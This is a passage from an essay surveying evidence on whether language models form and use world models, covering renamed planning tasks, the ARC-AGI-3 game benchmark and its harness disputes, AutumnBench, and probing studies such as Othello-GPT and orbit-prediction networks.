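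Acting one step at a time and seeing each result sometimes helped. In the walking task, R1 succeeded 92% of the time this way with the invented names. In Blocksworld, however, its score fell from 33% to 16%, so keeping track of the state can't have been the only difficulty.

Replacing some of the names in a planning problem lowers a model's accuracy, but by less than replacing all of them. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave the older model Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced. It solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. The additional failures came from badly formed actions and from actions whose preconditions didn't hold.

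Better instructions can make up for much of the performance lost to renaming. *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks* (2026) used a prompt that set out what to do, how to do it and why. With this prompt, a reasoning model solved up to 97.3% of random-string Blocksworld problems. The prompt may have supplied part of the strategy, but the result shows that the model could handle the strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have made up for most of the loss without such help by reasoning longer about the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

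People also find disguised puzzles harder. In 1985 the psychologists Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared the Tower of Hanoi with versions with the same structure but different stories, such as one about monsters changing the sizes of the globes they hold. The hardest version took people up to 16 times as long as the original. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people solved the version with changing globes in half the time when they could manipulate the pieces directly instead of using pencil and paper, which fits the memory-load explanation.

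These experiments measured time, whereas the tests of models count correct plans, so the two can't be compared directly. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that 39 of 50 people solved an ordinary Blocksworld problem, but it didn't test them on a renamed one. People might do badly on Mystery Blocksworld too, especially if they had to solve it in their heads.

A lower score after renaming is therefore weak evidence of pattern matching by itself. Memory load could easily explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6% drop. It is a much less convincing explanation for the results of GPT-4, which was given the translation, or of the trained planner that kept writing about blocks when the prompt never mentioned them.

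## Unfamiliar games that must be learned by playing

In classical planning problems, the effects of every action are given. A player of an unfamiliar game with no manual has to discover them by acting, and may also have to work out what counts as winning. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of 135 such games. The best language model at the time scored 0.5%. In November a model scored 100%, though with different software around it.

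### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The available actions vary by game and can include pressing up to five different keys, undoing the last move and clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. A model receives the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions on how to reply, but nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning.

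The foundation's designers made every game by hand. They left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so players could rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, shapes can rotate and things fall. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. After the first level, random key presses should almost never win.

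Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps another 55 for its own contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so memorizing the public games would help a model little.

### Scoring by the number of actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are also new to the game. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, its score for that level is

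S = (h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above 1. Suppose people need 10 actions. A model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 would score 1%. In practice, the official test stops a model once it has used five times the human number, so a level that it completes is worth at least 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. A model that wins only the first three levels, taking twice as many actions as people do, gets (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%, for the game. A model that wins only the first level of every game gets at most 6.7%. A total below 1% therefore means a model rarely got past the first level, or did so very slowly.

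The score measures how much experience of a game a player needs, without penalizing reasoning between moves. This makes it unusually relevant to Sutton's argument.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them won every level on their first attempt. The baseline for each level is the median result among the people who completed it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that every person could solve all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48%, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

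### How models failed in spring 2026

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten the classical planner LAMA on renamed planning tasks, so it could handle unfamiliar actions when given the rules. But it made almost no progress when it had to discover the rules itself.

A much simpler system, StochasticGoose, had done better in summer 2025, when it won a preview contest with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a small image-processing network that learned during play which actions changed the picture. The later test used different games, so the comparison is rough, and the program mostly explored, relying on chance to find a winning combination. Still, someone who shared Sutton's view could fairly have cited this result as evidence in March.

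The foundation's staff studied 160 runs on the public games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why the models failed. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18% with the foundation's standard harness, which is deliberately plain and has no tools. Coding agents compared the records of play with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* sorts the failures into three types.

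Most often, a model identified what an action did but didn't turn this into a rule it could use. In the game cd82, the player has to copy a target picture by turning a bucket and then dipping it. By its fourth action, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth, that another applied the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook new games for old ones, an error close to what critics mean by pattern matching. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as a version of Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, although ls20 is about combinations of keys. Other runs involved mistaken comparisons to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. In each case, the model assumed from a slight visual resemblance that it knew the whole game, and it wasted actions testing moves that belonged to a different one.

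In the third type of failure, Opus 4.7 won a level with a wrong theory and then kept using it. It won the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleports the active character, which was wrong but worked well enough on that level. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus applied a version of the same theory, clicking on each target to fill it, and never recovered. One win is weak evidence of a world model, which is why the general-agents theorem requires success across a wide range of goals.

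Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 mentioned the right idea more often but was less likely to commit to it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, it noticed the mirroring but went on to consider Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in ordinary tests, so ARC Prize had to use a special mode to get these explanations, which therefore come from a different setup than its score.

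### The rise in scores

Most of the scores that companies and newspapers quote come from one of two ways of running the test. With the standard harness, a model has to write anything it will need later in its visible replies. The newer "provider adapter" uses the model maker's own features to preserve private reasoning between moves and to summarize the history when it gets long.

The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and its analyses with standard-harness figures. Those figures come from the foundation's 4 December announcement, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

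| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

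The results page lists one score per model without identifying the harness. Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with 81.2%, so its 97.7% score must come from another setup, presumably the adapter.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. News stories compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different tests, and that TNW had made the same comparison. On the same test, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

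Many current models still score near the bottom. The results page lists an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, Inkling 2 Small at 2.55%, Muse Spark Open at 0.42% and Mercury 3 Preview at 0.17%, again without naming the harness.

Some of these models do well on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the player infers from a few pairs of grids the rule that turns one grid into the other. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and the DeepSeek model 78.1%. They can evidently infer a hidden rule from helpful examples chosen by someone else, but they do badly when they have to produce the examples by acting.

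Practice may explain part of that difference. The foundation suspects that developers' training data, deliberately or not, contained a great many puzzles like those in its earlier tests. In one check, a Gemini 3 model used the tests' usual number-to-colour code, though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore overstate how well models infer rules in an unfamiliar format.

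### How much of the failure was lost memory?

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could prove new mathematical results and finish a Pokémon game but could hardly play these small puzzles. They looked at its attempts and found two problems with the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 frames.

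A person in this position would forget their thoughts before each move and have to start again from a list of recent moves and a few brief notes. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarizing old history instead of deleting it. Sol then scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text.

The change closed 72% of the gap between Sol's score and OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, but only 29% of the gap to a perfect score. So forgetting was a substantial problem for Sol, but not the only one.

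Lost memory explains nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's shortfall with the standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the standard harness with the adapter at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter at the highest level, and 35.2% and 96.7% with reasoning switched off. The adapter runs also cost less.

One odd result fits the memory explanation. With the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning effort (17.5%). A model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. Low effort may have moved some of that thinking into private reasoning, which the harness deleted. ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation, and other causes are possible.

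Memory loss seems to explain only some of the failures in the spring. In ar25, Opus 4.7 discovered at its 227th action that the mirror's axis could move, but then began inventing rules about punching holes, as one would expect of a player that keeps losing its own conclusions. GPT-5.5's habit of reopening the question of which game it was playing could have a similar cause. But in ka59, Opus held on to a false theory, and better memory alone might have made the error harder to correct. In cd82, the two facts it failed to combine were only two actions apart, so the deletion of old messages can't have been the original obstacle.

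Lost memory can't explain the rise in standard-harness scores either. Scores rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, while models still had to write down any information they needed to keep. Newer models probably understand the games better and take better notes, but the scores don't separate the effects of understanding and note-taking.

The foundation and OpenAI disagree about which harness is fairer. The foundation argues that a generally intelligent system should decide for itself what to write down, and that a plain harness treats every company's model alike. OpenAI replies that nobody uses its models that way. The comparison with people supports OpenAI's position, since nobody erased the human testers' thoughts between moves. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts that different settings create "a potential parity issue" but doesn't mind as long as companies clearly report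 their settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

### Making a model test its theories

A harness can add more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. With Schema, the model first decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and uses the program to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the rules.

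GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% with its reasoning kept. Keeping its reasoning helped, but having to state a theory and test it seems to have helped more. Sol could evidently find out how these games worked, but it usually didn't without Schema.

The comparison slightly favors Schema. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran it with more reasoning and kept the better result. The public games are also the easy ones, and anyone designing a harness can study them.

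The foundation had already seen how misleading that can be. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness with three public games in mind. When the foundation tried it on other games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The first result means that Opus could read the grid and operate the controls. The second suggests that the harness supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others.

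The foundation's contest is a stricter test of such systems because the games are hidden and entrants must run open models on limited hardware without an internet connection. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won with a score of 72.56%. In the team's earlier entry, which took first place in June, a small language model played by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize reported at the time that the team had found the model did better when it improvised than when it was given hand-made tools.

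*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model. Its agents try short batches of actions to test a guess about the rules. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which remain available after the conversation becomes too long to keep. Recording rejected guesses directly remedies what happened to Opus in ka59, provided that the model tests the guess.

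Frieder built this system for these games, so its score reflects a person's understanding of what the task requires as well as the model's. This objection applies much less to GPT-6 Astra, because preserving its reasoning and summarizing its history give it no information about games.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

ARC Prize's staff also studied what Astra wrote while playing. In the game s5i5, which has parts that extend, retract and rotate, its notes included the line "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", which records the level, how far a part had turned and the mechanisms' lengths. In another line, Astra planned to extend the colour-8 mechanism to length 3, retract the colour-10 one to 2, then shorten the colour-8 one to 1. Astra had invented the notation for the game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 did something similar in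 July, when it wrote equations for reflections and solved five games that no model had solved before.

These notes are better evidence of a world model than a correct answer would be. The plan in s5i5, for example, lists what each action will do to the objects, in an order that makes sense only if those effects are right. In the spring, Opus 4.7 often identified the effects of actions in cd82 and similar games but never produced such a plan.

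Astra also learned quickly. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This contradicted the foundation's prelaunch expectation that a model might eventually finish the games but would need far more exploration than a person. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as people do.

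In another setup, Astra could write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what it saw on the screen. Human testers had no such tools, so this result is weak evidence of how Astra compares with people. But it is some evidence against Sutton's claim that nothing can surprise a language model, because Astra predicted outcomes, checked its predictions and had a way to find its mistakes.

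Sutton could point out that Astra's parameters stay the same while it plays, so this still isn't the lasting kind of learning he wanted. He could also point out that OpenAI trained Astra with a great deal of reinforcement learning as well as text imitation, so its success doesn't show that a model could learn to explore from text alone.

The result is harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that models trained mainly on human text can't work out the consequences of actions nobody has described. No text explains how the hidden games work. A developer could have trained a model on thousands of invented games in the same format, which would have made the format familiar and taught general habits of exploration. The foundation worries about this kind of preparation, but the model would still have to discover the rules of each new game for itself.

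The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, has argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he finds it vindicating that Astra builds such models. He thinks the main open question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

### What closed games leave out

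ARC Prize is similarly cautious about its own results because its games are deterministic and closed, with fixed mechanics and goals, and lack the complexity of the real world. It doesn't regard Astra as generally intelligent.

Determinism makes learning from experience much easier. In a deterministic game, an action always has the same effect when the full state is the same. By contrast, a cup on a stack of books may survive ten tugs and fall at the eleventh. Learning the risk takes many tries or some knowledge of friction, and someone who has seen ten successes may reasonably but wrongly conclude that tugging is safe.

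Mistakes in these games are also easy to recover from. Some games have an undo key, and human testers could restart a level whenever they liked. A wrong guess wastes only a few actions, so trying things is nearly always sensible. Experiments in a living room can do lasting damage, since finding out what happens to the cup may also ruin the carpet.

These games are also closed. Everything relevant is in the grid or follows from earlier moves, and at least two people have found a solution. Everyday hidden constraints are difficult because the description may leave out the important fact altogether. A model could therefore become very good at these games and still advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

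### Testing prediction, planning and change separately

Winning a game requires exploration, a theory of the rules, a guess at the goal and a plan, so a low score doesn't show which of these the player lacked. A player can also score high by learning only the rules that matter for winning, and might have no idea what would have happened elsewhere on the board.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates these abilities. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds. A player first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no goal or reward, and can restart the world at any time. It then takes a test in an altered version of that world. The player knows the type of test beforehand but not the particular question.

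Each world comes with three tests, which makes 129 in all:

- In masked-frame prediction, the player sees a partly hidden sequence of events and has to fill in the hidden parts of the final picture.
- In planning, the player has to find actions that bring about a given arrangement.
- In change detection, the rules change at some point, and the player has to report the first moment at which events depart from what the old rules would have produced.

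Warrier and colleagues compare these abilities to those of a cook in a familiar kitchen, who can judge how the food in a covered pot is doing, plan several dishes, and notice that someone has moved the knives to another drawer.

Formally, the test takes the original world M and a randomly chosen question ξ and produces

(M, ξ) → (M′, R, H)

where M′ is the altered world, R the rule for scoring what the player does there, and H the number of steps allowed. The scoring looks only at behaviour, so a person, a language model and a program with an explicit simulator can all take the same test. A question can concern the whole world instead of the part a player happened to visit, such as whether one arrangement can ever be reached from another.

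Change detection is the most informative of the three for novel situations. A player that has only learned which moves work can keep playing for some time after the rules change without noticing. To notice the first unexpected result, it has to know what should have happened. In the stack of books example, an agent that expects a tilted book to shift the cup can suspect glue when the cup stays put, whereas an agent that has only learned to lift the cup off first has no such expectation.

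Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five leading models on AutumnBench. The people did much better, which the researchers attribute to the models being worse at exploring and at revising their beliefs. ARC Prize later found the same weaknesses in GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The models tested on AutumnBench are much older than GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may well have narrowed. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is only indirect evidence of that, because a player can win those games without having to say when a rule it relied on stopped being true.

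## What models represent inside, and whether they use it

Researchers can watch a model win a game without learning what it expected its moves to do. If they have access to its internal activity, they can look for a world model there. Networks often contain a good deal of information about their current situation, but a model can contain a fact and still not use it when choosing its actions.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer, until the last layer produces a score for every possible next token. A probe is a simple predictor that a researcher trains to read a fact from these numbers. To look for the cup on the stack of books, a researcher could run a model on thousands of stories about stacks, some with a cup on top, and record the numbers at the end of each story. The researcher would then train the probe to predict from the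 numbers alone whether there was a cup. If it predicts correctly on new stories, the numbers contain that information.

A linear probe, the simplest kind, only takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model. A more complex probe can find more, but it may be working out part of the answer itself. The procedure of Richens and colleagues recovers a world model from an agent's choices. A probe, by contrast, can find information that never affects any choice, and this is its main weakness.

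### A board recovered from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, Othello-GPT, a small network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data contained only the names of squares, such as C5, in the order of play, without the board or the rules.

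After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It can't simply have memorized games, because a copy trained without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% when they applied it to an untrained network, whose activity contains some information about the moves by chance.

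Linear probes had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that such probes work well when trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black. So a probe can also miss information if the network represents it in different terms from the researcher's.

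To find out whether the network used the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited its activity until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions changed to match the edited board. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and extra moves, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the edit. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network wasn't recalling similar positions.

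This is strong evidence that a system trained only on sequences of symbols can learn to represent what the symbols are about, and use that representation. It counts against the general form of Bender and Koller's argument, at least for a world with 64 squares and fixed rules. The result also holds for larger networks. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found the board layout represented in them too (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

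### Accurate orbits and a false law of gravity

Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board for the task it was trained on. A world model should also help answer new questions about the same world, as Newton's mechanics did. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also gives the force on it.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would get from one to the other. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² > 0.9999). A high R² is easier to get here because planets move little between observations, but the network's squared error was also about 1/6,000 of the error from guessing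 that the planet would not move.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already predicted orbits from masses and distances should need few examples to learn this. For the planets of our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

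They repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a short formula that fitted the predicted forces. On five samples of predictions, it found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same program found the correct law all five times when a simple predictor had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so it was possible to pass the test.

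Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb instead of one law. All five samples came from the same retrained network, so the formulas are weak evidence that it contained five definite laws. More likely, no short formula described its predictions, but in either case it wasn't applying Newton's law.

### What a network treats as the same situation

The force test checks for one particular law, but Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when limited data fit several. The probe measures how a network generalizes from a few examples of a new task and, despite its name, doesn't read the network's internal activity.

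Suppose someone walks along a line of five positions, starting at position 1, and each move is left, right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. A network trained on such sequences learns never to step off either end. The test of whether it generalizes by position goes as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network further on 100 sequences, each with the label of the position where it ends.
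3. Ask the network to label new sequences.
4. Go back to the original network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

If the network generalizes by position, it should always give those two sequences the same label as each other. It should also often give different labels to sequences that end in different places. Write m(x) for the label that the retrained network gives to sequence x. The two scores are

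respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ end at the same position)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ end at different positions)

which the researchers rescale so that 0 means no better than an uninformative network and 1 is perfect. Both are necessary, because a network that labelled everything 0 would get a perfect score for respecting state.

On the five-position line, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but the model scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing state. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory after every move, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The networks did well when the line had two positions and worse as it got longer.

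The networks were more likely to confuse positions that allow the same moves, in this case positions 2, 3 and 4, than positions that allow different ones. Yet a network that never steps off the line has to keep track of its exact position somehow. It apparently had the information but didn't rely on it when learning the labels.

The result was similar for Othello. When the researchers trained networks to write out the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but frequently had the same legal moves as the true board. In those cases, the networks had recovered enough of the board to list the legal moves. This is consistent with the earlier probe results, since even accurate probes would often get some squares wrong. If a probe is wrong about 1.7% of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right only about a third of the time.

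The networks' incomplete representation of the board was evidently still useful for other questions. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to identify which colour had more discs on the board. One first trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Liu's team got a different result by building three assumptions into the training.

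Liu and colleagues first changed the input, giving their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers so that nearby places would look similar to it. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so their network started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training, its internal map was so distorted that a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clumps. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

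This caused small errors to build up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the past positions during training solved the problem by teaching the network to recover from its own errors.

With these two changes the network predicted orbits well, but it still favoured geometry over forces. The last change was to let it see only the two most recent positions. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is roughly

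r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is the acceleration caused by the sun's pull. Two positions supply everything except a, so the network has to work out the pull.

Linear probes could then read the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When the network could see 100 positions, the R² for force was about 0.9, but probes could read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. This Keplerian network fitted a curve to the past positions and extended it. It predicted better than the Newtonian version because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipse.

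The experiment shows that transformers can learn to compute forces, but it only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't test whether their Newtonian network would apply forces to a new task. Their problem was also easier because every orbit had the same sun. In the earlier simulations, the sun's mass varied up to tenfold, and a network needs at least three positions to infer it, because two don't show how sharply the path bends.

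The difference matters a lot in unfamiliar situations. If a passing star disturbed the planet, its old ellipse would no longer apply, but a network that computed forces could in principle add the star's gravity to its calculation.

### From small networks to language models

Othello-GPT shows that learning to predict sequences can produce a usable world model, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens in models trained on general text. The orbit network's failure is also hard to extend to language models. That network was trained only on coordinates, while language models are trained on many textbooks that state Newton's law, so they need to recognize when the law applies rather than discover it.

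Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of this with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning models from 2025. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave an "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for the rest. The prompt didn't say that the outcome was the force. The masses don't change within one system, so the force is a constant divided by the squared distance. With that rule, one example is enough to find the constant. Across five solar systems, most of the models' predictions were poor.

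The models had almost certainly learned the law, so this looks like another case of a model failing to apply knowledge it has, as when it states a constraint and then doesn't follow it. But five systems is a very small sample, and each answer required 450 calculated values, so some errors may have been arithmetic.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, examined the internal activity of four open-weight language models with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. They named the squares of a grid after unrelated words and gave the models a long random walk across it as a list of those words. As the list grew, the models' internal activity for words on neighbouring squares became more alike, until it formed something like a map of the grid. The layout was new, so the models couldn't have learned it in training.

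Lepori and colleagues call a representation "deployable" if it plays a causal role in the model's response and "inert" if it is present but doesn't. The map was largely inert. The models could reliably continue the walk if they did so immediately. But they did much worse when the walk was in a user's message and they had to begin a reply before naming the next square, even though the map was just as good.

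In a harder test, the models saw about ten examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and had to apply it to another word. They got about 40% right on a 4-by-4 grid, one of their better results. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right. So those models could learn the rule from examples but had trouble applying it to a map they had worked out themselves.

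The leading reasoning models of the time did somewhat better but were still unreliable. Writing out their reasoning may have helped, because a model can consult a map it has put into words. GPT-6 Astra used its notes on the lengths of mechanisms in an ARC-AGI-3 game this way. Outside researchers can't check what such closed models represent internally, so nearly all the direct evidence comes from much smaller models.

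### Walking into a wall

An agent might have an accurate internal map of its surroundings and still act badly because it doesn't use the map. Two studies of gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, tested this in grid worlds. At each step, the model receives the whole grid as text, reasons, and chooses one of four directions.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found that the model had a coarse internal map and that its moves were broadly consistent with that map. The model nearly always reached the goal in grids where it needed a key to open a door. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key, apparently out of habit.

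*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) studied 3,194 decisions by a language model in a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. Before the model began to reason, probes could read without error whether it held the key and whether the door was open, and could locate it within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time. The model still made bad moves. In three cases it walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

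To measure such mismatches, the researchers combined the probes' estimate of the situation with an estimate of how much the model valued each state, which they inferred from its choices. The belief-action gap is then

gap = maxₐ E[V(state after a)] − E[V(state after the chosen action)]

where V is the estimated value and E averages over the states the model might believe it is in. A gap of zero means that it took the action its own apparent beliefs and preferences favoured.

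The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its location was harder to read after reasoning, when the probes came within one square only 60.8% of the time. The model's actions therefore fit its apparent beliefs better after reasoning, even though those beliefs looked less precise.

These figures are rough, because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the gap must be error in the estimates. The wall collisions don't depend on the estimates, but there were only three, and a direct question may have made the model consider something it had overlooked when choosing.

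Better evidence comes from tests that interrupted the model as it reasoned and asked which move it preferred, along with six factual questions about the current situation. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of its six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. It went from a good move to a bad one 161 times. In 66 of those cases all six answers stayed correct, so a mistake about those six facts can't explain the change.

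The model's written reasoning had a much stronger influence on its moves. Okcu and colleagues added part of the model's reasoning from one decision to the prompt for another. The model then gave the move from the first decision a probability of 60% to 67%, and its original move in the second only 13% to 17%. Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct could also change its move, and usually did even when it had given its first choice a probability above 85%.

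Editing the model's activity had far less effect. The researchers could tell fairly well how decided the model was from its activity at the last few tokens of reasoning. But when they pushed that activity towards a particular move, the model made the move in 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random push of equal size. Replacing all of the activity at those tokens worked in 20.8% of cases. Other edits might work better, so the model may still have been using the information.

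### Why a readable fact may not decide the action

The untrained Othello network is the simplest example of why reading a fact from a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it. A probe got about 74% of the squares right from this network's activity, though the network couldn't have been using the board for anything. Any network's activity retains some information about the input, and a probe can pick it up whether or not later layers use it.

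Changing the input is an easier way to test what a model uses, but it needs careful design. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, varied the fields in agents' prompts and checked whether their actions followed the field meant to determine them. Two models chose correctly every time when they saw only that field, and at most 21% of the time without it. But the field contained the code for the correct action, so the models only had to copy it. When Jia substituted the field from a different event, GPT-5.4-mini followed it 95.8% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that the models worked out what to do, and it didn't examine their internal activity.

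A fact can also affect a model's scores without changing its choice. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a simple mathematical example that also applies to the stack of books. Suppose a model always gives "pull out the book" a score of 0, and gives "move the cup first" −1 if there is a cup and −2 if there isn't. It will pull out the book every time. A probe could detect the cup in every case the model gets wrong, yet the model hasn't discarded the information, because its final scores still depend on whether there is a cup. The cup raises the score for moving it first by 1, which is too little to change the choice.

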